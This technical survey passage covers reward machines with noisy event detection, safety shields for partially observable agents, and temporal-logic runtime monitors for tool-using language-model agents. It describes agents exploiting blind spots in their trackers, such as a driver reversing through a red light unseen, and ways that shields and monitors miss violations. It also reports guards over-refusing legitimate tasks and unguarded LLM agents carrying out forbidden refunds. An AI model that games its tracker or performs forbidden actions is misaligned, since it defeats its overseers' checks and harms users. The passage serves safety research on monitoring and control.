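In the traffic-light domain, the agent must fetch a package and drive home, and it receives a penalty on its return if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so naive tracking always treats the agent as not having run a red light. The agent learned to reverse through the junction because it was faster.

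Each of the three kitchen chores is already done with probability 1/3, and the robot can see which are done only from inside the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step outside as a new 1/3 chance that a chore has been done, so the robot's belief that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98% after ten. The robot wandered around outside while its belief that the kitchen was clean approached certainty.

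Both failures came from the information the policy received, although they look like reward gaming, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. The miner raises its recorded progress without making any, and the driver avoids the one view that could show a violation. But the rewards in training were correct. The miner earned nothing for its extra digs, and the driver was penalized for running red lights. In gold mining, for instance, the agent's value estimates were averages over machine states, weighted by the tracker's belief, so each extra dig made its position look more valuable. Improving the tracker helped, which changing the reward function would not have done.

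The difference disappears if nobody can supply true rewards and the designer computes rewards from the tracker's belief. The miner would then be rewarded for digging twice in the same place, which is reward gaming in the full sense.

### How much the trackers helped

Li and colleagues averaged their results over eight runs in each domain. In colour matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar of a named colour, one of 18 possible colours, and then enter a portal. They trained neural-network detectors for the colour matching, traffic light and kitchen domains, using 2,000 labelled episodes of random behaviour per domain (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps).

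With temporal dependency modelling, agents learned about as fast and performed about as well as agents that saw the true labels. Agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any domain. This second comparison gave the trackers an advantage, because they used labelled episodes that the memory-only agents did not have.

Agents sometimes performed well even when the tracking was inaccurate. Naive tracking worked in the kitchen because its error happened to help the robot. Each chore is more likely to be undone than done, so the tracker marked all three as undone, and the robot went in to look. In colour matching, only temporal dependency modelling tracked progress well on random behaviour, but the trained agents succeeded with all three trackers, probably because they drove close enough to a pillar to leave no doubt that they had reached it.

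The main limitation is that training requires true rewards and, for temporal dependency modelling, the true machine state at every step of thousands of episodes. A simulator can provide both. A courier's designer could also put water gauges in the floor of a training warehouse and remove them later. But if the courier rarely enters a wet corridor in the recorded episodes, the tracker has few examples from which to learn to recognise that failure.

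*DeepDFA* doesn't need event labels, but it still needs the true rewards. A neural network takes each image and outputs a probability for every possible event. A second component, which encodes the known reward machine as matrices, turns these probabilities into a belief over machine states and a predicted reward. Training adjusts the image network until the predicted rewards match the true ones.

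In one example, the agent must find a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then go to a door without touching lava. The network must learn from the rewards which images show which object. If the rewards are the same for the pickaxe and the gem, the network cannot learn to tell them apart. This does no harm in this task, but the network might fail on a later task that needs only the gem.

### Learning the machine from unreliable events

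So far the designer has supplied the reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the machine from unreliable detections. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended Prob-IRM to neural-network policies and continuous environments.

Each proposition has its own sensor, and Bayes' rule converts the sensor's output into a probability. In an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports coffee. The probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine is

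0.99 × 2/108 / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 65%,

because there are so many other cells in which a false alarm can occur.

With unreliable sensors, a trace that contradicts the current machine may only reflect a sensor error, and a machine that explained every trace would reproduce the errors. Prob-IRM therefore treats traces as evidence of varying weight:

1. It turns each recorded trace of probabilities into ten definite traces. For each proposition at each step, it draws "true" or "false" at random with the recorded probability.
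2. Each distinct trace becomes an example with a penalty, which is larger if the trace came up more often. The method also balances the penalties so that successes, failures and unfinished runs all count.
3. A logic-based learning program, ILASP, looks for the machine with the lowest total of its own size and the penalties of the examples it fails to explain. It can thus ignore a rare trace if explaining it would make the machine more complicated.
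4. The agent learns a policy from its observations and a belief over machine states, which it computes by independent updating. Its reward is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure, with extra shaping rewards for progress.
5. At the end of each episode, the method compares this belief with the actual outcome. If the average mismatch is too large, it learns a new machine and the agent starts its policy afresh.

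The last step requires someone or something to report with certainty whether the run succeeded, failed or was unfinished. Prob-IRM therefore needs reliable information about final outcomes, though not about individual events.

The 2024 experiments used an office grid in which a reported event was real with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, agents often did as well as agents with a handwritten machine. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a task with coffee and mail, and the two noisiest versions of a task with four locations to visit in order. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, learning did not finish within 24 hours at a probability of 0.5. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.75.

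In 2026, the researchers tested probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 on three office tasks and three tasks with moving coloured balls. With noise in the first sensor, or in both the coffee and mail sensors, Prob-IRM generally matched the handwritten machine's performance, although it took longer to do so on the office tasks. It performed worse than the handwritten machine on the four-location task at 0.8, because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier learner that treated all detections as correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it. Recurrent networks failed the office tasks and the hardest ball task.

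Agents learned to visit up to three locations in order at 0.8, but began to struggle at four and did badly at five. If each event has an 80% chance of appearing correctly in the trace, all three do so in 51% of runs and all five in only 33%, so clean examples become scarcer as tasks get longer. Finding the machine also becomes slower. On the four-location task at 0.8, ILASP took 27% of the training time on average and 75% in the worst case.

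Prob-IRM also has the double-counting problem of independent updating. If an agent stays at the coffee machine while its sensor keeps reporting coffee, its belief rises to 65% after the first report, 88% after the second and 96% after the third. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this and report little practical impact, but one of their results suggests that it can matter. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the agent with the correct handwritten reward machine did worse than the agent with a learned one. Small false probabilities of having finished accumulated at every step, and an episode ended once they reached 50%. They accumulated more slowly with the learned machine. A correct reward machine is therefore not always the best one to use with a faulty tracker.

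### Vision-language models as event detectors

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so a designer can ask it whether the robot is holding the parcel without training a detector. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o drawings of the traffic-light grid and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. Its answers worked nearly as well for naive tracking and independent updating as those of a detector trained on labelled data. But naming the colour of a square in a drawing is far easier than telling whether a real robot is holding a parcel.

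*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recordings of robots trying to handle objects. The recordings came from 14 sources, 12 of them real robots. Given an instruction and a recording, each model had to decide whether the attempt had succeeded. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5.

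The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and GPT-4o scored 0.69, though stronger general-purpose models are now available. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether the robot had made contact. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the recording to the relevant region raised the best score by only about two percentage points.

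Results from a single robot can be much better. Navasardyan and colleagues cite a 2025 project, WorldGym, in which GPT-4o reached 0.89 on one robot's data. In *RoboJev*, a model that Chen (2026) trained on 52,598 records of robot attempts reached 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one type of robot arm. In *FailBench*, by contrast, all five models trained to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Specialised training seems to work well for robots and scenes like those in the training data and poorly elsewhere. A designer should therefore measure a detector's accuracy on the robot that will use it.

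The courier's *parcel* depends on contact, which these models are worst at judging. Suppose 70% of grips succeed, and the model outputs "success" for 80% of good grips and 60% of failed ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.60. One "success" output then raises the probability of a good grip only from 70% to 76%. If the courier runs the model on ten nearly identical frames and treats the outputs as independent, ten "success" outputs raise the probability to 98%, even though a model consistently biased towards "success" could easily make the same error on all ten frames.

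*RM-VLM* uses a vision-language model as the detector and accounts for its error rates. The researchers need some correctly labelled recordings to estimate how often the model detects each event when it happens and how often it reports the event falsely. A language model supplies the probability of each set of propositions in each machine state. The tracker can then use the fact that some events are impossible at certain stages, for example that a locked drawer cannot be open.

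To see the effect, suppose the courier's machine records a delivery at *handover*, when the parcel lands on the depot's counter. The tracker gives 60% to "parcel held" and 40% to "no parcel". With a parcel, a handover happens at this step half the time, and without one it never does. The detector catches 90% of handovers and has a 5% false-alarm rate. It now reports a handover:

| What happened | Probability together with the report | Belief after the report |
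|---|---|---|
| The courier had the parcel and handed it over | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 88.5% |
| The courier had the parcel and still has it | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 4.9% |
| The courier had no parcel | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 6.6% |

The report is also evidence that the courier had the parcel, so the probability of "no parcel" falls from 40% to 6.6%. Independent updating would convert the report into an 88.5% chance of a handover and apply that figure in every machine state, which would leave "no parcel" at 40% and put "delivered" at only 53%.

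At each step, the method uses the belief to compute the expected total reward that the machine has given so far, and the agent receives the change in that total. If later evidence shows that an event did not happen, the agent loses the reward for it, so it gains less from false progress. In three simulated domains, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents whose rewards came from other methods based on vision-language models.

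Querying the model at every step of online training would take too many resources, so the researchers train a small classifier to imitate its labels. If the model consistently mistakes an empty gripper for a full one, the classifier will learn to do the same. The tracker will then count each repeated error as new evidence, because the update still assumes that the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next.

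## Shielding an agent that cannot see the full state

In a fully observable environment, a shield looks up the current state and permits the actions that are safe there. The courier's shield cannot do this because it receives the same unreliable floor reading as the courier. It can instead use the set of states that are still possible, the probabilities of those states, or the predictions of a learned model. This choice determines what the shield can guarantee and how many actions it blocks.

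### Blocking actions by what is still possible

The shield of Carr and colleagues uses only the belief support. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes a partial model, which lists the states, the actions, and the transitions and observations that can occur. It needs no transition probabilities and no rewards.
2. A solver computes a winning region of supports for the reach-avoid specification.
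3. While the agent acts, a state estimator tracks the support. After an action and an observation, the new support contains every state that the action could have led to and in which that observation is possible.
4. Before each action, the shield works out the new support for every observation that could follow. It permits the action only if all of these supports are in the winning region.

When a courier is in the hall with the support {dry, wet}, the shield permits reading the sensor or taking the long route but blocks the corridor.

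If the specification only forbids certain states, every policy that keeps to the permitted actions satisfies it, even from the first training step. But a shield for this specification would let the courier drive into a dry room from which it could never reach the depot. Carr and colleagues therefore compute their shields for reach-avoid specifications, which also rule out such dead ends.

A reach-avoid shield keeps the target reachable but cannot make the agent go there. For example, a courier could keep reading its sensor forever without taking a blocked action or delivering anything. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the target with probability one if its policy is also fair, meaning that in any situation that recurs infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. A policy is fair if it always gives each permitted action a fixed, nonzero probability. The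 theorem does not limit how many steps the agent may need, and an agent that stops exploring after training may no longer be fair.

The two kinds of specification also need different models. If the shield only has to keep the agent out of certain states, the partial model may include extra transitions but must not omit real ones, as with a visible environment. If the agent must also reach a target, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. Suppose that in the model, pushing a jammed door sometimes opens it, but the real door never opens. The shield may then let the courier into a room whose only exit is that door, where it stays dry but can never deliver the parcel.

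In both cases, the designer must correctly specify which observations are possible in each state. If the designer assumes that the sensor never misses water but it sometimes does, a single false "dry" reading removes "wet" from the support, and the shield then lets the agent enter a wet corridor.

### Learning with the shield, and without it afterwards

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds in which rewards are rare:

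- In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it.
- In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must not crash or run out of energy.
- In Evade, Avoid and Intercept, an agent with limited sight escapes from, keeps away from or catches other robots.
- In Rocks, an agent must find out which rocks are dangerous before it collects one.

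The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. The researchers trained agents with five deep RL algorithms. For REINFORCE, which learns from complete episodes, they counted violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode, and averaged them over the six worlds:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
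| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated its specification in 63% of training episodes. After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agent did so in nearly half of the remaining episodes, because it had never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield had blocked. When the shield was phased out gradually, its probability of intervening fell from 1 to 0, so the agent committed a few violations at a time and learned from them. This is a reasonable way to train an agent whose mistakes are not catastrophic, but it would not suit the courier if one wet crossing destroys it.

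The shield also sped up learning in most of the worlds. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so its experience included successes from the start. In Avoid, an unshielded agent settled in a corner out of the patrolling robots' reach and earned about −100, while the best policy earns 991.

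Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input also helped, but less than shielding did. An unshielded agent that received its observation, the support and the list of safe actions still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. An agent that knows the possible states can still choose an action that is unsafe in some of them. In one Obstacle run, an agent trained with DQN rated a move south highest because it was good from most of the agent's possible positions, but from its actual position the move led into a trap.

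Shielding did not always help. In Evade, the shield seldom blocked anything important and barely changed the reward. DQN and its variant DDQN struggled to converge even with a shield. In Refuel, shielded agents did worse when episodes were very short, because the shield sent the rover back to recharge, while unshielded agents risked an empty battery and often arrived in time.

### What certainty costs the courier

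Because "wet" never leaves the support of the courier's belief, the shield would not let the courier enter the corridor even after a thousand "dry" readings in a row. A rule that only requires 95% confidence that the corridor is dry would let it enter after one.

Suppose that the courier reads its sensor once, that delivery takes 15 steps through the corridor and 30 by the long route, and that the reading itself takes no time:

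| Rule | Average steps to deliver | Runs with a wet crossing | Dry deliveries if the long route is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-support shield | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Enter if at least 95% sure that the floor is dry | 18.9 | 2% | 72% |
| Always enter | 15 | 20% | 80% |

When both routes are open, the shield adds about 11 steps per delivery compared with the confidence rule, a modest delay if water ruins the robot. When the long route is closed, the courier's support is not winning, so the reach-avoid guarantee never applies, and a shield that enforces only avoidance would keep the courier in the hall forever.

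A designer who finds the shield too restrictive can delete rare events from the model, for example by modeling a very accurate sensor as perfect. The shield then permits more actions, but its zero-risk guarantee depends on the risk threshold the designer applied by hand when deleting events, which may not be documented.

### Splitting a large model into parts

A large environment can have so many supports that computing a single shield takes too long. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each.

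Each part contains its own states and its exit states, which are the states in neighbouring parts that the agent could enter by leaving. The agent cannot act in exit states. Forbidden exit states stay forbidden, so a local shield also prevents unsafe exits. If the target lies outside the part, the exits that lead towards it become the local target. At run time, each local shield uses the portion of the belief support within its part, and the agent may take only actions that every local shield permits.

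The table compares total computing times. A run timed out after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

| Environment | States in the full model | Single shield | States in a part | Compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 second | 26 | 2 seconds |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 101 | 1,504 seconds |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 seconds | 651 | 150 seconds |
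| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 seconds | 2,501 | 213 seconds |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 seconds |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 seconds |

The paper claims to increase the size of environment that a shield can cover by two orders of magnitude, but its figures support a smaller increase. The largest model for which the single shield finished had 10,368 states, and the largest full model of known size that the compositional shield covered had 49,235, about five times as many.

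Agents with compositional shields committed no violations. During training, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for unshielded agents. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs, while unshielded agents succeeded in 40%.

Splitting the model can make the shield more restrictive. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) use a similar division in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* and give an example with four rooms. From one cell, the only safe path to the goal leads into the neighbouring room and back. A single shield for the whole model classifies the cell as winning, but the room-by-room analysis does not, because neither room's shield covers the whole path.

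Local shields can also fail when the agent does not know which part it is in. Suppose it may be in the west room, where only "left" is safe, or in the east room, where only "right" is safe. Each local shield permits a different action, so no action satisfies both. A single shield would have kept the agent out of this position, because the combined support is not winning. The safety theorem of Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu shows that no permitted action leads to a forbidden state, but not that a permitted action always exists.

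### When the error rates come from data

Carr and colleagues' shield ignores probabilities, and the 95% rule needs exact ones. The courier's designer is more likely to have test results. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, assume that the designer knows exactly how actions change the state but must estimate how often the perception system errs. Their method starts from an ordinary shield that lists the allowed actions for each true state, and extends it to an agent that cannot see that state:

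1. From labelled recordings, it computes a confidence interval for the probability of each perception output in each state.
2. While the agent acts, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the belief in each state. Together these bounds form an envelope, which contains every belief that is consistent with the intervals and with what has happened so far.
3. For each action, it finds the belief in the envelope that gives the lowest probability that the action is allowed in the true state. It permits the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

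Suppose the designer tests the floor sensor on wet floors and on dry floors, and it errs in 10% of the tests on each. With 20 tests per floor, the 95% interval for each error rate runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. With 200 tests, it runs from 6.2% to 15.0%. The courier's worst-case confidence that the floor is dry is then:

| "Dry" readings in a row | 20 tests per floor | 200 tests per floor | Accuracy known to be 90% |
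|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

With β = 0.95, a courier may enter the corridor after one "dry" reading if its designer ran 200 tests, but needs three if the designer ran only 20. More test data therefore lets the courier enter sooner, whereas no amount of data would do so under the belief-support shield.

With only two floor conditions, these bounds are easy to calculate by hand. For larger problems, Scarbro and Mangal use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Predicting the effect of an action is linear in the belief, but updating the belief after an observation is nonlinear because it multiplies an uncertain belief by an uncertain probability and then divides by a total that depends on both.

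The method replaces each product with linear inequalities that all of its possible values satisfy, and rescales the variables to remove the division. It then solves one linear program for each bound. The envelope can be larger than the true set of possible beliefs, so the method may block a safe action, but it never allows one that fails the test.

Let γ be the lowest probability that an action on the original shield's list keeps the agent within a designated safe set, and let λ be the probability that all the confidence intervals contain the true values. If the agent starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions, then with probability at least λ over the collected data,

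Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ.

To bound λ, the method adds up each interval's chance of missing the true value. For the courier's two error rates, 95% intervals give a joint confidence of at least 90%.

The bound falls quickly as the run gets longer. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it is 36% for 20 steps and 28% for 25. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.997. The bound is low because it assumes every permitted action carries the full 5% risk, whereas most carry less.

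The model assumes that the true error rates stay within the intervals, but new lighting or a dirty lens could push them outside. It also assumes that errors are independent once the true state is known. If they are not, the second and third rows of the table would be far too optimistic.

### Where each shield gets stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four problems. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must use a camera to stay near the runway centreline, and in CartPole, a cart must balance a pole. They adapted the other two, Obstacle and Refuel, from the earlier experiments and made Refuel harder by hiding whether the rover had crashed or still had fuel.

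The "latest observation" shield has no memory. The "single belief" shield tracks one belief with the estimated error rates, and the "sampled beliefs" shield tracks up to 500 beliefs drawn from within the intervals. An agent was "stuck" if its shield blocked every action. Each cell gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck, at the threshold with the fewest failures:

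| Shield | TaxiNet (16 states) | Obstacle (50 states) | CartPole (82 states) | Refuel (344 states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief support | 9, 91 | 1, 99 | 1.5, 0 | not computable |
| Latest observation | 8.5, 91.5 | 1, 99 | 1.5, 0 | 0, 97.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5, 15.5 | 16, 52.5 | 1.5, 0 | 0, 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5, 26.5 | 8.5, 86 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Envelope | 25.5, 21.5 | 5.5, 80.5 | too slow | too slow |

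In TaxiNet, almost every camera output can occur in several positions that need different steering. No support is winning, so the belief-support shield leaves the aircraft with no permitted action in nearly every run. Some runs could still fail because the shield's guarantee applies only from winning supports. In Obstacle, the agent has only three different observations for 50 states, and the result is much the same. In CartPole, a single observation nearly identifies the state, and all the shields that could be run perform equally well.

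Where both are available, the envelope fails less often than the single belief but leaves more runs stuck. A designer who dislikes stuck runs as much as failures would therefore prefer the single belief. In TaxiNet, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs safely at its best threshold, compared with 53% for the envelope. In Refuel, the shield without memory completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%. None of these figures would satisfy an aviation regulator, and a shield cannot supply information missing from the camera image.

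Refuel also shows that the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a shield is to compute. Carr and colleagues computed a shield for their 270-state version in six seconds. The harder version has 344 states, but its hidden variables produce so many possible supports that computing a shield became infeasible. The envelope was also too slow on the harder version. In TaxiNet, it needed 83 milliseconds per step, compared with 21 milliseconds for sampled beliefs and 9 microseconds for a single belief.

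Scarbro and Mangal also tested a conformal shield. Its perception system outputs a set of states that should contain the true state at a chosen rate, and the shield permits only actions that are safe in every state in that set. On a simulated version of TaxiNet, the conformal shield's safest setting failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield ignores earlier observations, so it cannot use them to rule out states.

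### Shields inside a planner

An agent with a simulator can plan at every step instead of learning a policy. Sheng and colleagues add belief-support shields to Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), a tree search that represents the belief by a collection of sampled states called particles. They check actions at one of two points:

- Prior pruning removes unsafe actions from the current step before the search begins. The simulated futures may still contain actions that the shield would block later.
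- On-the-fly backtracking checks every simulated action and cuts off a branch as soon as its particles form a support outside the winning region.

They combine each check either with a shield for the whole model or with shields for its parts. The table shows the versions that divide the model. Reaching the target earns 1,000, each step costs about 1, and the figures are averages over ten runs:

| Problem | States | Unshielded return | Visits to unsafe states without a shield | Return with prior pruning | Return with on-the-fly backtracking |
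|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 742 | 40.0 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008 | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run visited an unsafe state. In the last three problems, the shield for the whole model had not been computed after an hour, so only the divided version could protect the planner. On the largest problem, shielding raised planning time from 0.9 to about 1.4 seconds per step.

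Prior pruning often led to much lower returns than backtracking because it estimated an action's value partly from futures that the shield would block. An agent that plans to take a shortcut, for example, may walk to it before finding it blocked. Backtracking estimates values from futures that passed the shield's checks.

The shield's guarantee is weaker when the belief is approximated with particles. Suppose the courier's planner uses 10,000 particles. After four "dry" readings in a row, the probability of a wet floor is about 0.004%, so the expected number of "wet" particles is 0.4, and most sets of 10,000 contain none. The support then appears to be {dry}, and the shield lets the courier enter the corridor even though the floor could still be wet.

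Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for prior pruning and say that a large enough collection of particles avoids it. Backtracking also checks only sampled states, so it needs enough samples too. For the courier, the number of particles acts as an unintended confidence threshold.

### Shields over a learned model

If nobody can write a model of the environment, the agent may be able to learn one. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) builds on Dreamer, an agent that compresses its history into an internal ("latent") state and learns to predict how that state will change. The paper adds a network that predicts whether a latent state violates the safety specification. The designer no longer has to describe the environment, but training requires a signal that reports each violation.

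Before each action, the latent shield proposed by He and colleagues uses a learned model to sample several imagined futures. If too many of them contain a violation, the shield tries other actions until it finds one with a safe future, and it picks at random if there is none. The method is an approximate form of bounded prescience shielding, which looks a fixed number of steps ahead in the real simulator. Early in training, the learned model may label everything unsafe and prevent the exploration that would correct it. Training therefore starts without the shield and introduces it once the model's predictions have improved.

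In a grid world with a fixed layout, the trained agent entered unsafe squares 0.3 times per episode with a shield and 2.25 times without one. When the layout changed between episodes, it entered them 4.5 times with a shield and 33.7 times without. The shield helped less during training. With a fixed layout, the shielded agent committed 1,262 violations and the unshielded agent 2,306. With changing layouts, the shielded agent committed 14,018, only 8% fewer than the unshielded agent's 15,309. A shield with access to the true simulator allowed no violations with either type of layout.

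He and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety and that its safety depends on how faithfully the learned model captures the environment. Unless the model is trained beforehand, the agent must also visit unsafe states to learn what they are. For example, a courier would have to drive into water before its shield could predict the result.

The shield looked ahead only two steps in the grid world and six in the other test, where a car brakes at the edge of a cliff, so it may intervene too late. The tests also provide little evidence of how the shield handles hidden states, because the grid world's images show the unsafe squares and the car's observations include its speed and its distance from the edge.

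### Assumptions and guarantees compared

In the last column, the courier has just received one "dry" reading from its usual sensor:

| Shield | What the designer supplies | Guarantee | Is the corridor open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief support | all possible transitions and observations, with no superfluous transitions if there is a target | no violation from a winning support; a fair agent also reaches the target with probability one | no |
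| Compositional | the same, and a division into parts | no permitted action leads to a violation, but there may be no permitted action | no |
| Envelope | exact transition probabilities, labelled perception data and a shield for visible states | safety for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, with confidence λ in the data | with β = 0.95, yes after 200 tests per floor and no after 20 |
| Shielded planning | a simulator, and the model for a belief-support shield | no violation if the particles include every possible state | no, unless the particles miss "wet" |
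| Latent | reports of violations during training | none | yes if the learned model predicts a low enough risk |

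## Temporal rules for language-model agents

A shield can also check the actions of a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to software tools, such as functions that look up an order or issue a refund. The model writes a tool call, a program executes it, and the model receives the result as text. The calls and results form a finite trace, so designers can write rules about them in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), and the shield can check each call against these rules before the program executes it.

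*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that most existing defences apply rules to one call at a time. Such a rule can cap the size of a refund but cannot require an earlier identity check. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) constructed four traces in which each call is legitimate on its own but the sequence breaks a rule. A guard without memory misses all four violations, while an automaton catches them.

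### From a rule to an automaton

Suppose a shop's agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Let *refund* be true when the agent calls the refund tool, and *verified* when the identity tool returns a customer record. The rule is:

(¬*refund* U *verified*) ∨ G ¬*refund*

The second half covers sessions without a refund. Without it, an agent that only answered a question about delivery times would violate the rule by never verifying anyone. The automaton has three states:

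| State | After *refund* | After *verified* | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| unverified | violated | verified | unverified |
| verified | verified | verified | verified |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Before each call, the monitor works out the next state and blocks the call if that state is "violated". Since *verified* depends on a result, the monitor can evaluate it only after the tool has returned. A short log looks like this:

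| Step | Proposed call | Decision | Result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find customer by email | allow | "not found" | unverified |
| 2 | refund order 17 | block | – | unverified |
| 3 | find customer by name and postcode | allow | customer 88 | verified |
| 4 | refund order 17 | allow | "refunded" | verified |

If the designer had defined *verified* as "the agent called the identity tool", the failed search in step 1 would have counted, and the monitor would have allowed the refund in step 2.

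The rule still has a gap, because nothing in the log shows that order 17 belongs to customer 88. A similar rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by comparing the customer record with the order's owner in the shop's database. Another approach is to track the rule separately for each customer. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with travel bookings, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

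### Three rule languages

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, offers rule templates such as "Before" and "After", which it translates into first-order logic. For each proposed tool call, a solver determines whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call. *VIGIL* (2026) can also reduce each decision to one solver query because the recorded trace is finite.

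ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, writes its rules as LTLf formulas over a fixed list of tests on calls, results, permissions and counters. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. Checking a call requires neither a solver nor a second language model.

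MENTOR uses a language model to translate a company's written manual into temporal formulas and constraints on call arguments, such as "business class only with an urgent reason and no economy seat left". The system then solves a game against the environment, as in the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, and marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress. When it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, because an agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may keep trying it. In one test, a guard with a language model as judge blocked 50 calls in a row for a reason that misrepresented the manual.

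### Compliance, task success and overhead

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Their utility score counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks and model | Runs without a violation, unguarded | With Agent-C | Utility, unguarded | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
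| Retail, GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

On 17 retail tasks in which the user asked for something forbidden, the unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 29% of runs, and the guarded one never did. The perfect scores follow from the design, since the system blocks every call that would break a written rule. They do not show that the rules capture everything in the shop's policy. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average task time from 333 to 480 seconds.

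ContrAgent was much faster. On SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains, Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of running Gemini 2.5 Flash. An unguarded task took about 2 seconds:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
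| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

Prompting and judging prevented violations largely by refusing legitimate requests. Prompting was also less effective with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, blocking only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But an automaton can enforce only the rules it has. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from various models, their rules caught about 75% of them. They attribute the rest to missing rules rather than misread events.

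Anand and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed. On four domains of the MANTRA benchmark, MENTOR raised this share for GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. On banking tasks from AgentOrca (also called SOPBench), it raised the share for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 0% to 76%.

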